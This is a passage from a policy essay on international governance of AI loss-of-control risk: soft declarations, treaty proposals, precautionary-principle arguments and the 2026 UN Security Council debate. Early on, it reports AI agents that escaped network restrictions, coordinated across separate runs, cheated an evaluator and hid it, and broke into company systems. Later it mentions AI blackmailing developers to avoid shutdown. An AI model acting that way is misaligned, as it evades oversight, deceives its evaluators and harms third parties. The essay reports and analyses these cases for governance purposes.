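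In September the panel followed this with a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which summarises a real incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

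The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This is broader than the definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, which both depend on how hard it would be to regain control. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

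The panel found that stopping the agents this time gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase diplomats associate with the Security Council.

This comes close to the first development that the advisory body said might justify an agency. But nobody is assigned to decide whether that development has occurred. The advisory body's 12 months are over, and the panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. Any decision is up to member states, as the advisory body said it would be.

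### The case for soft texts, and whether states kept earlier promises

Supporters of soft law can point first to its speed. The Bletchley countries settled their wording within weeks of the leaked draft, while the Convention had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature. A declaration can also include parties that a treaty cannot. Companies signed in Paris alongside governments, and the United States and China could both agree to the Bletchley text without legislative approval.

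Another advantage of the non-binding texts is the shared evidence they have led to. The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit, and the UN panel came out of a non-binding expert report. If states ever negotiate a treaty on loss of control, they will need an agreed account of the danger, which the report and the panel are already producing.

Non-binding rules can sometimes change behaviour too. The advisory body cited the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has no treaty behind it. But its influence depends on banks treating countries that ignore the standards as riskier, which costs those countries money. A government that ignores the Bletchley Declaration faces no such cost. The advisory body wrote that compliance in AI governance generally "rests on voluntarism."

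The AI summits have a short and mixed record. Governments met again after Bletchley and have continued the expert report, but they did not fulfil a harder promise. According to TVC News, governments and AI companies had agreed that the Paris summit of February 2025 would define red lines, meaning levels of risk that would require international action. The summit instead "went the other way", and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity".

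The 2025 Paris statement instead promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that dozens of countries signed it, including China, France and India. The UK refused partly because the statement did not deal with harder questions about national security. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The paper also calls the statement the most inclusive from the three summits held by then. Wide membership is an advantage of soft law, but here governments got it with a very short text that left out the red lines.

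Governments kept the promises that required little of them and dropped the one that would have required them to agree on when a developer has to act. That doesn't show they will break the next promise, but they still haven't done the work needed for such an agreement. In 2023 the Bletchley countries put evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools on their agenda, and in November 2026 the Paris signatories were still committing to establish a common framework for evaluation. The Call for Control proposes an institution that convenes states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but none of the 2026 texts sets a threshold.

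## The dispute over a binding treaty

Some lawyers think states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even if recent texts omit it. If so, a new treaty would mainly specify how to perform that duty. Otherwise, states would have to create the duty first, and in late 2026 they disagreed sharply about whether to try.

### The argument that a duty already exists

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in three steps.

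1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a state that faces a serious or irreversible danger may not cite scientific doubt as an excuse to put off cost-effective precautions.
2. The right to life requires a state to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create, as well as to refrain from killing them arbitrarily.
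3. Experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity, but the precautionary principle exists for exactly this kind of disagreement. States must therefore regulate AI now and may not wait for proof.

International courts have been slow to treat the precautionary principle as binding on all states. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making it customary law. Druzin and colleagues quote both passages in a footnote, but rely on more favourable textbooks and on the many environmental treaties that contain the principle. They also cite the tribunal's 2024 opinion on climate change, which says states "must apply the precautionary approach". That opinion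 concerned marine pollution, where a treaty already imposes the underlying duty. A trend towards customary law does not make the principle binding, just as the International Court of Justice found that treaties foreshadowing a ban on nuclear weapons did not themselves create one.

The 2011 opinion does help them answer some lawyers' view that the principle permits states to act early but doesn't require it. The chamber held that a state sponsoring a mining contractor must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that hosts a frontier developer is in a somewhat similar position, although it does not formally sponsor the company's work.

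Extending the precautionary principle from the environment to AI is harder. The Rio Declaration's statement of the principle ends with the words "to prevent environmental degradation", and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the principle's reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". Druzin and colleagues answer that states have applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and that the original purpose of environmental law was to protect people. But their health examples come mostly from particular treaties or EU law. These examples show that states can agree to extend the principle to a new technology, but not that it already applies without such an agreement.

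Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Almost every option carries some risk, so a strict precautionary principle can end up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, a limit on AI might prevent a catastrophe but delay a cure for a disease. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these, he accepts a large margin of safety, provided regulators choose the least costly means of achieving it. This works if only one of the options could end in catastrophe, but someone who thinks AI is humanity's best defence against the next pandemic would say that both could.

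An argument based on the right to life may not need to rely much on the precautionary principle. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies, and the duty also covers threats that don't come from a person. After the OpenAI incident of summer 2026 and the UN scientific panel's warnings, a government would find it harder to call loss of control over AI unforeseeable.

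It is less clear how soon the danger must be. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. In cases about protecting particular people from attack, the European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and immediate risk". It has taken a broader approach to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near homes, and frontier AI development is arguably one of these activities.

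Even if a court accepted the whole argument, states could largely choose how to meet the resulting duty. They would have to assess the risk and have laws on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the dangerous activity. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. The duty they describe would bind states, apply to developers through national law and cover extinction, but outsiders could check little beyond whether a state had assessed the risk and passed some sort of law.

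Enforcement is a further problem. Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has tribunals that hear complaints. This is an advantage in Europe but of little use against the United States or China, since neither belongs to a regional human rights court. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed but not ratified it. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on nuclear weapons, but such opinions do not bind states.

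### What a new treaty might forbid or require

A treaty could specify what the older law leaves vague. The most restrictive proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

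If a treaty only banned superintelligence, developers would not know when to stop, because nobody can reliably predict whether a training run will produce it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, tried to solve this problem in a 2025 draft agreement, which would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model and prohibit some research. The United States and China would lead the coalition, whose members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

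Red lines would restrict developers less. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

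An escape is easier to recognise than superintelligence, though observers usually recognise it only after it has happened. OpenAI's agents had already escaped their test environment by the time Türk spoke, so a treaty with this red line would need to specify what a developer must do once a model crosses it. It would also need outside testers, because a company that had to stop work whenever its own tests found this behaviour would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

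A third approach is to build an institution. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites and account for the material there, whereas the International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization, which has no comparable right to inspect. An AI body on the nuclear model could inspect data centres, while one on the health model would depend on governments to report incidents promptly and honestly. The Call for Control asks states to explore an institution that could "enable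 verification". This institution would be closer to the nuclear model if states gave it inspectors.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, invited the heads of three AI companies.

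ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted governments to act. Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation, listed in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

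- narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons
- systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments
- common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents

The prohibition most resembles treaty law. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing such weapons by any means, but it has no verification system, so verification would be new. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast and accurate incident reporting. These proposals could all work through a treaty, but Xinhua does not report that either executive asked for one.

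The United States opposed any such move. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. In the Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The objection is to international control itself, so a voluntary text might not satisfy Washington either.

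British foreign secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the companies that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". The UK plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Standards can be voluntary, so this is not a call for binding law.

In the Security Council's discussion of AI, France came closest to calling for a binding treaty. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to make rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to the Chinese-language news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls.

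China supports a role for the UN without asking for a treaty. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique". China Daily (2026) reports that another Chinese envoy said the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called for a governance framework and standards that "enjoy broad consensus". This wording leaves room for binding rules, but also for China to block any it dislikes.

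The Security Council could create binding duties without a treaty. UN members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and in 2004 the Council required every state to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. But the United States has a veto, and its position makes such a resolution very unlikely for now.

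Smaller agreements are more realistic. The Center on International Cooperation notes "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents", so the two governments can evidently reach some agreements that don't involve a global institution.

The companies are divided too. Figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September some executives signed an agreement with Trump that focused mainly on self-regulation.

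### Guterres's appeal in Barbados

On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the most ambitious timeline so far. He asked UN member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

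A "framework" can be a treaty, like the Council of Europe's, or a set of voluntary guidelines. In these reports, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for oversight but did not insist on binding law. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the idea.

The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing chips. Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A treaty that only restricted AI would therefore offer many governments too little in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses a similar problem by combining a ban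 on acquiring weapons with a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### The objections

Some opponents doubt that the risk is real. The Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, complained that a California safety bill would make developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues also quote, argues that "there is no consensus that we face existential risks from AI" and that regulators should wait until they know more.

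Supporters of early action answer demands for proof by quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who said in the 1991 climate negotiations, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the danger exists. The OpenAI incident showed that AI agents can evade controls and break into other companies' systems, which is far short of the ability to kill everyone. This gap in the evidence is a better argument against an immediate ban than against testing and incident reporting, which are much less burdensome and would help narrow the gap.

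Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, made a related complaint at the Security Council, saying that fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about AI. (At the same meeting, Barrot compared the current state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) But Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, was open to rules and suggested mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do. He also objected to a few companies or countries controlling powerful systems. A treaty that licensed only a handful of developers could make that concentration worse.

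Lost benefits are central to the American case. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, two critics quoted by Druzin and colleagues, argue that a precautionary approach to AI will "limit innovation and discourage adoption". How much benefit would be lost depends on the treaty. Mandatory testing would delay a new model, while a cap on training could prevent it from being built. Amodei, who wants international standards, also told the Council about an Anthropic discovery that might be useful in gene therapy. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's systems in use but might prevent some discoveries of this sort.

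Any ban also needs a definition that lets developers know before training whether a project is lawful. "Superintelligence" is hard to apply at that stage because it describes a result. A limit on computing power is much clearer, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more capability from the same number of chips. A treaty could let a technical body revise the limit. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works somewhat like this, since its parties can tighten controls on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty each time.

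Verification is difficult because AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, as Druzin and colleagues, who favour regulation, point out. Chip tracking would help with the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, but much less with a copied model running on ordinary rented servers or with research that improves a small model. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on new frontier training, but nobody has a comparable method for recalling a model that is already public.

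Negotiations can also take too long. States spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and frontier AI changes within months. But the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of what became the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and the General Assembly endorsed an agreed text that December. That speed depended on the two leading powers wanting a deal, a condition missing in 2026. States can also save time by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

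The most difficult objection is that some states may not join. If China joined a treaty and the United States did not, China would put itself at a disadvantage against its main competitor, and the same is true in reverse. Negotiators can protect those who join by requiring named states to ratify the treaty before it takes effect, but any one of those states can then block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states and has never entered into force.

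Türk's appeal to countries in the supply chain suggests another way to apply pressure. A Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could block sales to developers in countries that stayed outside a treaty. Their companies would lose a great deal of business, though, and both governments depend on the United States for security.
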